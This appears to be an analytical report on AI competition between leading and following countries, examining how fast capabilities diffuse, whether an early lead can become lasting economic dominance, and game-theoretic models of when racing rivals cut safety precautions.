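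A better method would track how fast the cost of the cheapest model at each level of capability falls. It would still combine savings from better algorithms, which everyone can use, with savings from training on a stronger model's answers, which only followers can get. The cost of catching up can therefore fall much faster than the cost of moving ahead.

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in about 25 months if the cost of reaching it falls threefold a year, but in less than seven months if it falls 60-fold a year. Chinese labs have been closer to the faster rate. Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, apparently with less than a tenth of the training compute.

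The models also get cheaper to run. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, five months later, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. These are list prices, which include whatever profit each company makes, so the underlying costs may have fallen less. But the figures suggest that a country with few chips could make wide use of a capability soon after matching it.

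### Has takeoff begun?

Epoch's index shows one clear acceleration of the frontier, in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. We would also expect the frontier to speed up if AI were already automating much of AI research, but the timing suggests that reasoning models caused this acceleration.

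Since then, progress has been close to linear, with no sign of acceleration. The frontier rose about 15 points a year from the first of those models to GPT-5, and about 13 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released in April 2026.

The scores are too uncertain to rule out an acceleration, though. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, with a range of 155.8 to 167.5, which is compatible with a pace of anywhere from 8 to 25 points a year. If the pace doubled tomorrow, the frontier would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single score. In Gan's illustrative takeoff, the leader covers half the index in the last three months. Most of such a takeoff could be over before it was visible in the index, especially if the leader kept its best systems private.

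A straight line could also hide a growing contribution from AI. Each new point might take more research than the last as the easier discoveries run out, in which case progress would stay steady only if research effort kept growing. The scores don't show how much of that extra effort comes from people, chips or AI systems. Finding out would require comparing a laboratory's progress with the staff and computing power it used. If progress continued at the same pace while both stayed constant, AI would be the most likely explanation.

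AI can also improve faster in one field than in others. AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps it has seen. This kind of uneven progress could make a small overall lead decisive, as Sotala suggested, even though it isn't a takeoff in the sense of automated research.

### Has diffusion kept up with the frontier?

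The acceleration of 2024 is a rough test of whether δ rises with the speed of research. The frontier's pace has more than doubled, so if diffusion had kept up, the lag should have fallen by more than half. Instead, Epoch's estimate of the lag for open models rose from an average of three months in the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. This suggests that copying did not accelerate as much as research. The evidence is weak because the earlier average includes a year of the faster period and followers were changing their staff, budgets and methods at the same time. AISI's results for hacking point the other way, since the lag was shorter in 2026 than in 2025 even though the frontier had advanced rapidly.

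The United States is now restricting both distillation and rented chips, which may provide a clearer test. If diffusion supplies 80 percent of China's progress, as in Gan's calibration, and the restrictions stopped all diffusion, Chinese laboratories would move at a fifth of their former speed. Their lag would grow by about 0.8 months every month, rising from six and a half months to nine after about three months. If the restrictions stopped only half of the diffusion, the same increase would take at least six months. If the lag hardly changed, it would mean that the restrictions let diffusion through or that Chinese laboratories depend less on American ones than Gan assumes.

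The answer affects how much time the United States could lose without falling behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Qian quotes and examines this passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Amodei treats the lag as if it were the catch-up time, but in Gan's main case the catch-up time is twice as long as the lag.

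The figures on computing power suggest a middle value. In Gan's full calibration, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a country with a sixteenth of the leader's chips, equally good AI and equal skill would do research at 25 percent of the leader's pace. The calibration puts the follower's own research at only 13 percent of the leader's pace, which gives the 12-month catch-up time. At 25 percent, his simulations of a more self-reliant follower imply a catch-up time of a little over nine months. This estimate compares whole countries, and a Chinese laboratory with an unusually large share of the country's chips could be faster.

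None of these measurements comes from a period when research ran many times faster than usual. The largest speed-up in the data is a little more than a doubling, while the takeoff models in earlier sections assume speed-ups of ten times or more. At ten times the present pace, a six-month lag would mean a gap of 70 points on Epoch's index, more than twice the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. If diffusion also became ten times faster, the lag would be 18 days and the gap would still be 7 points.

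## Can an early lead grow into lasting economic dominance?

A lag of six or seven months matters little if the follower can make it up later, but if the leader can use those months to start growing faster than everyone else, its economy could stay ahead even after its rivals have equally good AI. In his post for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world this way, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

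### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have grown at roughly steady rates, doubling their output about every 30 years. Steady growth preserves relative size. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work people can, to end this stability. Countries cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers today, but with AGI and capable robots they could, and the output of those artificial workers would pay for more of them. A similar cycle may have sped up growth before. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) observed that growth in world output accelerated greatly over the last 10,000 years, when more output could support more people. In the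 richest countries, output per person has grown steadily for the last 150 years, which he attributes partly to falling birth rates.

He represents accelerating growth with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting size, t is time in years and k is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k times the current size, so larger economies grow faster. With k at 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop like this:

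| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 2.0 | 51 |

The smaller economy reaches size 2 in year 50, so it is always 50 years behind. As with Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway, the gap widens rapidly even though the time lag stays constant. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, which is impossible, so the argument works only if growth continues long enough before it hits a physical limit.

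For one country to produce nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson acknowledges that many economists doubt growth would accelerate this much. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls that pace unprecedented even for poor countries catching up rapidly, and treats models of explosive growth as useful thought experiments with limited methods. Davidson replies that at the limits of technology, the number of robots and factories could perhaps double in weeks.

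### Trade, supply chains and precedent

If countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the countries that produce the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks the United States could achieve lasting economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The American share is already about a quarter and cannot rise eightfold, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

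Even then, in Davidson's equation, a bloc that starts with 60 percent of world output would have to increase its output almost 200-fold to reach 99 percent. The rest of the world would triple its output in the meantime, so its people could be much richer than today and still be economically irrelevant.

No country makes everything it needs, which makes it harder to stop trading with the rest of the world. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and would soon recover if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also reduce its trade gradually, or negotiate better terms by threatening to stop trading.

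A supplier may have more bargaining power than this suggests. In the discussion under Forethought's post, Davidson himself points out that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and work with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answers that a leader with superhuman AI could buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to equip a competitor. Davidson thinks this would still take the leader many months, about as long as its lead.

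A bloc might also hesitate to exclude others for fear of setting a precedent. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them exclude the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that nobody is excluded in the first place. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy, or a single country whose government can prevent a breakaway.

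### Why diffusion is harder to overcome

Davidson considers diffusion the strongest objection. A leader can overcome the other obstacles by accepting a temporary loss, but to stop diffusion it has to restrain its own companies, which profit from selling to foreigners. It would also have to keep restraining them for as long as its rivals had something to copy.

Catch-up growth is the historical reason to expect copying to work. In the twentieth century, Japan, South Korea and later China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt technologies others had already invented. South Korea and Japan closed most of their gap with the United States in income per person, but India closed much less of its gap, so the chance to copy doesn't guarantee success.

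AGI may make diffusion even stronger. Davidson gives the example of German factories that build robots with the help of American AI. The robots would count as German output, Germany could tax them, and each generation would help build the next one there. A leader could then outgrow the world only by blocking diffusion, which would take a large effort. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort, as might a coalition of allies.

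Kokotajlo disagrees, for the same reason he expects leaks to stay slow. Foreign engineers working at human speed would need months or years to copy a new product, and if the leader's economy was developing 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete by then. Davidson sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with more clues. It turned out that Davidson was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was imagining followers with only people or much weaker AI.

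Davidson then conceded that copying might be too slow in a very fast software intelligence explosion. In that case, he estimates, a six-month lead could be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times faster and are much smarter. But he expects software progress to reach limits eventually, after which followers would get equally good AI. They could then catch up if building robots and factories still took years. Kokotajlo expects the software progress and the industrial buildup to overlap, so that the leader already has more than half of the economy that matters before anyone else's AI is as good.

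Much therefore depends on how fast physical capital can double. The table shows how fast a leader's capital must double to overtake the rest of the world's in six months, if the rest stands still:

| Leader's share of world capital at the start | Required doubling time |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3.8 months |
| 5 percent | 1.4 months |
| 0.25 percent | 3 weeks |

The last row is roughly Davidson's case of a single company with $1 trillion of capital in a world with $400 trillion. He gives the company nine months, so its capital has to double every month. He estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AGI. At that rate, a country with a 25 percent share would have only 32 percent after six months. He has since accepted that the better AI available at the end of a software explosion might make capital double faster, but he would still bet against the company.

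A leader could also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns, such as the sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the remaining energy when it became possible to collect it, the country's share of output would no longer shrink when others caught up technologically. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could take nearly everything.

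### Three ways for a lead to feed on itself

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, includes diffusion in its model from the start. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. Such an advantage need not bring political control. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in an exchange with Davidson under Forethought's post that the American economy is already about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's.

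The model follows a leader and a follower through three gaps. Δx is the gap in the quality of their technology, Δz is the gap in deployment (how much they have adopted AI), and Δh is the gap in hardware. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. After any initial advantage has faded, the gaps change at these rates:

- technology: λxΔx + βΔz
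- deployment: ρΔx + λzΔz, minus a penalty if deployment outgrows hardware
- hardware: λhΔh + μΔy, where Δy is the gap in income

The three λ (lambda) terms describe how each gap's size affects its own growth. A negative λx means the technology gap shrinks through diffusion. β (beta) is how much a country improves its AI by using it, ρ (rho) is how much deployment increases when AI improves, and μ (mu) is how much extra income goes into hardware.

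In Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, a lead can compound through frontier progress alone if λx is positive. Better AI then helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it.

If λx is negative, a deployment flywheel can still make the lead grow. The leader uses AI more widely, learns from this, improves its AI and therefore uses it more widely still. With enough hardware, the lead compounds when:

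βρ > λxλz

Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own, and β and ρ are both 0.3. A deployment lead of 1 can sustain a technology lead of 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, which can sustain a deployment lead of 2.25, so the gap grows. If β and ρ were 0.1, a deployment lead of 1 would sustain a technology lead of only 0.5, which would sustain a deployment lead of only 0.25, and the lead would fade.

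Hardware shortages slow the flywheel but make another loop possible. The leader invests its extra income in chips and data centres, uses them to run more AI, learns from that and earns more. If investment responds quickly to differences in productivity, the lead compounds when:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

If λx is −0.15, λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0225. The lead then grows if β is 0.5 but shrinks if β is 0.4, so a modest difference in how much countries learn from using AI could decide the outcome.

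### What happened in 4,000 simulated races

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with initial advantages lasting between 3 and 24 months. In half of the simulations, capital moved quickly to wherever it was most productive, and in the other half it accumulated slowly.

| Initial advantage | Lead fades (fast / slow capital) | Hundredfold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow capital) |
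|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A hundredfold gap after 20 years means the leader grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs (16 to 38 percent of the total), the lead compounded but stayed below a hundredfold. On average, the leader's income in these runs was only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years, too small a lead to call dominance.

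A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. This follows almost directly from the equations, because whether a gap grows depends on the model's parameters, not on the gap's size. The model therefore cannot show whether there is a critical lead beyond which followers stop catching up, as there is in Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic form.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. Of the rest, 80 depended on hardware reinvestment and only two on the deployment flywheel. With RAND's ranges, about six in seven of the runs with a negative λx satisfy the flywheel's inequality, but deployment usually outgrows the available hardware before the flywheel can create a large gap.

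In a shorter article by Sytsma, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. Some runs with an explosion took only three years. Even with an explosion, reaching that gap usually takes much longer than the takeoffs in earlier sections.

### How much do the assumptions decide?

These percentages are shares of sampled assumptions, not probabilities. The range for λx matters most. Sytsma sampled it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62 percent of runs. Within his other ranges, every positive value makes the lead compound, so his choice of ranges determined the direction of those runs before he simulated anything.

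We can separate the model's result from this choice. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 percent. Readers can then substitute their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is:

| Chance that λx is positive | Share of runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 13% |
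| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (RAND's sampling) | 51% |
| 90% | 70% |

The upper end of the range is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from Forethought's work on the software intelligence explosion, assuming that automation makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. These assumptions give a technology gap that widens by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so a λx of 0.5 widens the gap that quickly only when the leader's technology is already about 2.7 times as good.

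The feedback also continues for 20 years, whereas Davidson expects a software explosion to gradually stop. With λx at 0.5, a 10 percent technology lead would by itself grow to more than a hundredfold in less than eight years, and its growth would keep accelerating. Sytsma notes that if catch-up became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off, though at a very large size.

The fastest diffusion in Sytsma's range halves a technology gap in about 2.3 years. In Gan's calibration, the gap halves in six and a half months, more than four times as fast. The comparison is rough, since Gan's index measures frontier AI and Sytsma's measures the technology of a whole economy. If Gan's rate did apply, hardware reinvestment would rarely be enough to make the lead compound. Even with β and μ at the top of Sytsma's ranges, hardware advantages would have to fade by less than about 18 percent a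 year.

Other simplifications have less predictable effects. The model has only two blocs, with no third countries or alliances, and the follower cannot buy AI services from the leader. It also assumes that AI systems stay under control and that AI replaces human labour perfectly, although Sytsma shows that relaxing the labour assumption does not rule out a decisive advantage.

### Responding after the gap appears

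Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by responding once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technical progress and restricts its hardware, much as tight export controls might. "Ecosystem containment" limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. He applied each policy to the runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap:

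| Policy | Prevented with a positive λx | Prevented in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In runs with an intelligence explosion that still reached a hundredfold gap despite strong denial, the denial delayed that gap by an average of only 1.3 years. If the follower acted well before the gap reached fivefold, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps instead of 12 percent.

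This result is pessimistic mostly because Sytsma assumed the policies were weak. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it makes λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, which is true of 12 percent of the positive values in his range. For medium and weak denial, the figures are 8 and 4 percent, close to the shares of outcomes they prevented. A policy that could halt the leader's research would produce a very different result.

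Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That is plausible for an intelligence explosion, where the gap widens fastest. But force mattered a great deal in the other runs, where strong denial at a fivefold gap worked three times as often as weak denial. Those figures come from only about 80 runs.

### Adoption decided earlier contests

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a historical reason to doubt that leading at the frontier is enough. According to a review published by the IMF (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise a country's power only once they have spread across its whole economy, which takes decades. Ding calls this spread "diffusion", which this report calls "adoption". He rejects the popular "leading sectors" theory, in which a country becomes dominant by being first to use a disruptive technology in a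 few key industries.

Cotton textiles were Britain's most spectacular new industry during the Industrial Revolution. But in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands mainly because it gradually mechanized the rest of its economy, using better iron and machine tools. Later cases also count against the leading-sectors theory. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States.

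Ding's explanation is that some countries train many more people to install, adapt and maintain new machines. This practical knowledge usually moves with the people who have it. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) gives the example of Samuel Slater, who brought his experience of English cotton mills to the United States and built the country's first viable spinning mill within a year. Rhode Island then pulled ahead of places where nobody had such experience, though its lead, like Britain's, eventually ended.

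Several analysts apply this history to AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is training for a sprint to AGI when it faces a "diffusion marathon". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) likewise expects the lasting benefits to go to countries that put inventions into widespread use. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races with China, only one of which is innovation at the frontier.

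Sources disagree on who would win a long race to spread AI through the economy. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China was far from being a scientific superpower when its ability to spread technology through its economy was taken into account. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports and hospitals.

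China has tried to spread AI through its industry since Ding testified. HBS AI Institute's *The AI Race Goes Global* summarizes a working paper in which Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire describe how the Chinese state invests in AI for industry through more than 2,000 funds. With money from a city government, the robot maker UBTECH reportedly went from building the first robot of a new model to the thousandth in six months. But one subsidized plant is weak evidence about a whole economy, and Chen and Rithmire find that AI use is still concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Settling the question would require comparing how much AI raises output in ordinary firms in both countries.

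### Would AGI break the pattern?

Sytsma's model also covers a case he doesn't simulate, in which one country has better AI and the other uses AI more widely. In the flywheel example above, with ample hardware, the two kinds of lead count equally, so the country with the larger lead pulls ahead, and Ding's better adopter could win. But if λx is 0.3, λz is −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.1, the adopter pulls ahead only if its lead is more than five times its rival's technology lead, with both measured in logarithms. Adoption is therefore a good guide to the winner if AI progresses like earlier technologies, but it becomes a poor one if AI progress strongly reinforces itself.

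AGI could also make adoption much faster. If a shortage of trained people slows the adoption of new technologies, AI that can do an engineer's work removes much of the obstacle. A factory could have expert advice on every machine from the first day. Countries with weak technical education would gain most from this, provided someone sold them the AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) models a country that builds no advanced AI but uses foreign systems over the internet. In the model, the country's firms gradually approach the global frontier, at a speed that depends on how well the technology spreads.

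Construction would remain slow for longer. Sytsma cites estimates that a data centre takes 15 months to five and a half years to build, and a chip factory two and a half to six and a half years. Even smartphones, which needed little new construction by their users, took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption. In an 18-month takeoff like Gan's, the leader could therefore have vastly superior AI while most of its factories, power stations and hospitals had changed little.

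If the contest stays economic, this delay gives followers time to obtain comparable AI and build their own robots, as Davidson expects them to do once software progress slows. But Kokotajlo doubts that the leader would let them. A government that knew its rivals would catch up in six months could spend those months sabotaging their projects or pressing them into unfavourable agreements, using its far better AI to plan these moves.

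## Do rivals race harder when the gap is large or when it is small?

A leader could also use a six-month lead for safety, by testing each system for longer before deploying it. Whether it can do this without being overtaken depends on its rivals, and diffusion changes their incentives in two opposite ways. It lowers the value of finishing first, because the loser soon has much of what the winner has, and this prize effect encourages caution. But diffusion also keeps rivals close together, which encourages them to cut corners because a small shortcut is more likely to decide a close race. We can call this the closeness effect.

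### A worked example

Suppose two countries are racing to build an AI system that is worth 100 to the winner, and each has a 50 percent chance of winning. One is considering cutting its safety testing, while the other keeps its testing in place. The cut would improve the first country's chance of winning but add a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which both countries lose everything.

| Situation | Loser gets | Cutting corners adds | Payoff from care | Payoff from cutting corners |
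|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diffusion | 0 | 20 points | 50 | 63 |
| Diffusion shares the prize | 60 | 20 points | 80 | 79.2 |
| Diffusion also makes the race closer | 60 | 40 points | 80 | 86.4 |

Cutting corners raises the country's chance of winning to 70 percent but carries a 10 percent risk of a disaster that would wipe out the prize. Without diffusion, if the prize is worth 100 and the loser gets nothing, the country's expected payoff is 0.9 × 70 = 63. If diffusion gives the loser 60, the country has less to gain from winning and more to lose in a disaster, so being careful is slightly better. But if the race is also so close that cutting corners adds 40 percentage points to the chance of winning, cutting corners is better again.

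The prize effect is weak at first and then becomes very strong. With a 10 percent risk of disaster, this is how much a shortcut has to add to the chance of winning before it pays:

| Loser gets | Smallest gain that makes cutting corners worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 points |
| 30 | 10.3 points |
| 60 | 22.2 points |
| 80 | 50 points |

If the loser gets 80, the shortcut would have to guarantee victory just to break even.

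If the other country can cut corners too, both can end up worse off. Suppose the loser gets nothing, cutting corners raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and the two risks of disaster are independent. If both countries cut corners, their chances are equal again, and each expects 40.5 instead of the 50 it would expect if both were careful. But a country that stays careful while its rival cuts corners expects only 27, so neither wants to be the careful one.

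A wide gap gives the leader little reason to cut corners, even if the loser gets nothing, but it can give the rival a strong one. Suppose winning is worth 100, the leader has a 95 percent chance of winning, and the risk from a shortcut reduces the expected payoff by a tenth. The leader expects 95 if it stays careful. A shortcut could add at most 5 points to its chance of winning, so it would expect 90 at best. The rival expects only 5 if it stays careful. If a shortcut would add 20 points to the rival's chance, it would expect 22.5 and do better by gambling. If the shortcut would add only half a point, the rival would expect slightly less than 5 and do better by staying careful.

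### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes both effects with a single formula. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

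Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the outcome depends only on enmity and on Δ, the leader's lead in capability over the second-best team:

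winner's safety = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the lead is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the second team expects 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from letting the leader win. To win instead, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, which would also give it about 0.4. It gains nothing, so the leader wins with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety enough to win. With an enmity of 1, the leader could go no higher than 0.4, and the risk would be 60 percent.

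Diffusion reduces the gap (Δ) by keeping rivals close and reduces enmity (e) by giving the loser a share of the benefits. Halving both leaves the winner's safety unchanged, so diffusion makes this race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the gap. If leaked methods cut the gap from 0.4 to 0.2 but enmity falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, the winner's safety drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

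Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk of disaster when chance determines each team's capability. For capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
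| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is seldom weak when there are many teams. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

Surprisingly, a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own, a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. If they know everyone's, the winner is reckless whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. But when enmity between teams is low and their capabilities vary little, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

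The formula also implies that two exactly equal teams will take no precautions, even if they are only slightly hostile. This is hard to believe. It follows from the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference.

### Luck and secrecy

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A state's lead in performance, after subtracting what it spends on safety, now improves its chance of winning without guaranteeing it:

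chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more. If the outcome is mostly luck, states have little reason to cut corners even when they are level.

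Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew roughly what remained to be done, and the work had become secret and hurried. AI may follow a similar course. If developers can predict how much capability another month of work or another data centre will add, they will also know how much capability they give up by spending a month on safety testing.

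Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy makes the race safer. When states learn one another's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut corners if they are close. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher. So the warning about such knowledge in *Racing to the Precipice* applies mainly to races in which small leads are decisive.

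Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, but the Soviet Union never proved its claims, and the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. In 1961 the Americans learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and President Eisenhower responded by prioritising an American satellite programme that he had let proceed slowly. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than race.

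These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them and each has other explanations. Treaty members, for instance, also get access to civilian nuclear technology and risk retaliation if they build a bomb. Building more missiles also differs from building them less safely. The missile case is still a useful warning for AI, since a country that cannot see its rival's private models may race harder because it wrongly believes it is behind.

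In the model, diffusion also creates a risk that the worked example leaves out. If the loser obtains the technology anyway, its carelessness can cause a disaster too. Emery-Xu and colleagues represent this by letting the loser's safety account for up to half of the total. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. When states don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, and enmity is 0.9, the formula implies that safety falls by 45 percent if the winner's and loser's safety count equally. Fast diffusion could therefore make states less careful even if it reduced the prize for winning.

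### Rivals who can see each other stop

In these models, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot react to the other's choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead studies two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The risk comes from pushing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

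Two firms never race forever if each immediately sees when the other stops and if continuing eventually becomes too dangerous for a firm whose rival has stopped. Past that point, a firm that stops first knows the other will stop too. The firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would, and may go much further.

How much further the firms go depends on how strongly a lead affects market share. In one of the paper's examples, if the two firms always split the market equally, the chance of disaster before they stop is about 22 percent. If a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 percent of the market, the chance is between 44 and 78 percent. The parameter values are only illustrative, but the closeness effect causes the higher risk. When the firms are level, a small advance increases a firm's market share at a rate of 50 percent per unit of progress. For a firm three units ahead, which already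 has 95 percent of the market, the rate is 5 percent.

Knowledge makes the race safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model but usually more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues', because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, they can keep racing indefinitely, since a firm that stops falls behind without persuading the other to stop. Faster news can also backfire if each firm suspects that the other will never stop, because both may then wait for proof before stopping. Armstrong and colleagues' result applies better to a final sprint that leaves no time to react, while Fudenberg and Koh's applies better to a long race in which rivals can observe each other.

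In the model, both firms start level and advance equally fast, so it cannot show what a laggard would do. Other models suggest that the laggard may be the most dangerous participant.

### Capable but frustrated laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. Knowledge has three levels, and in each period a state has some chance of reaching the next. It can deploy now or wait until it knows more. Deployment is safe at the highest level. Below that, a state can deploy either the most capable version it can build or a weaker version it understands better.

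A laggard at the lowest level has only a crude version, which it barely understands. If it catches up with a leader at the middle level, it can achieve the same performance much more safely. In one of the paper's illustrations, the risk of disaster is 11 percent each time a laggard deploys the crude version, but only 1 percent once it has caught up. A wide gap can therefore be more dangerous than a tie. Whether it is depends on enmity and on how well the laggard's crude technology works:

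| Enmity and the laggard's technology | What the laggard does | Safer situation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low enmity | Waits until deployment is safe | Both are safe |
| Moderate enmity, or crude technology that seldom works | Waits unless it catches up | A gap |
| High enmity and crude technology that often works | Deploys before it understands the risks | A tie |

In the last case, the leader may take more risks as well, hoping to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

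The paper compares the states to runners who can cheat by taking a shortcut. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those who are hopelessly behind give up. The runner most tempted to cheat is far enough behind to lose an honest race but close enough to win with a shortcut.

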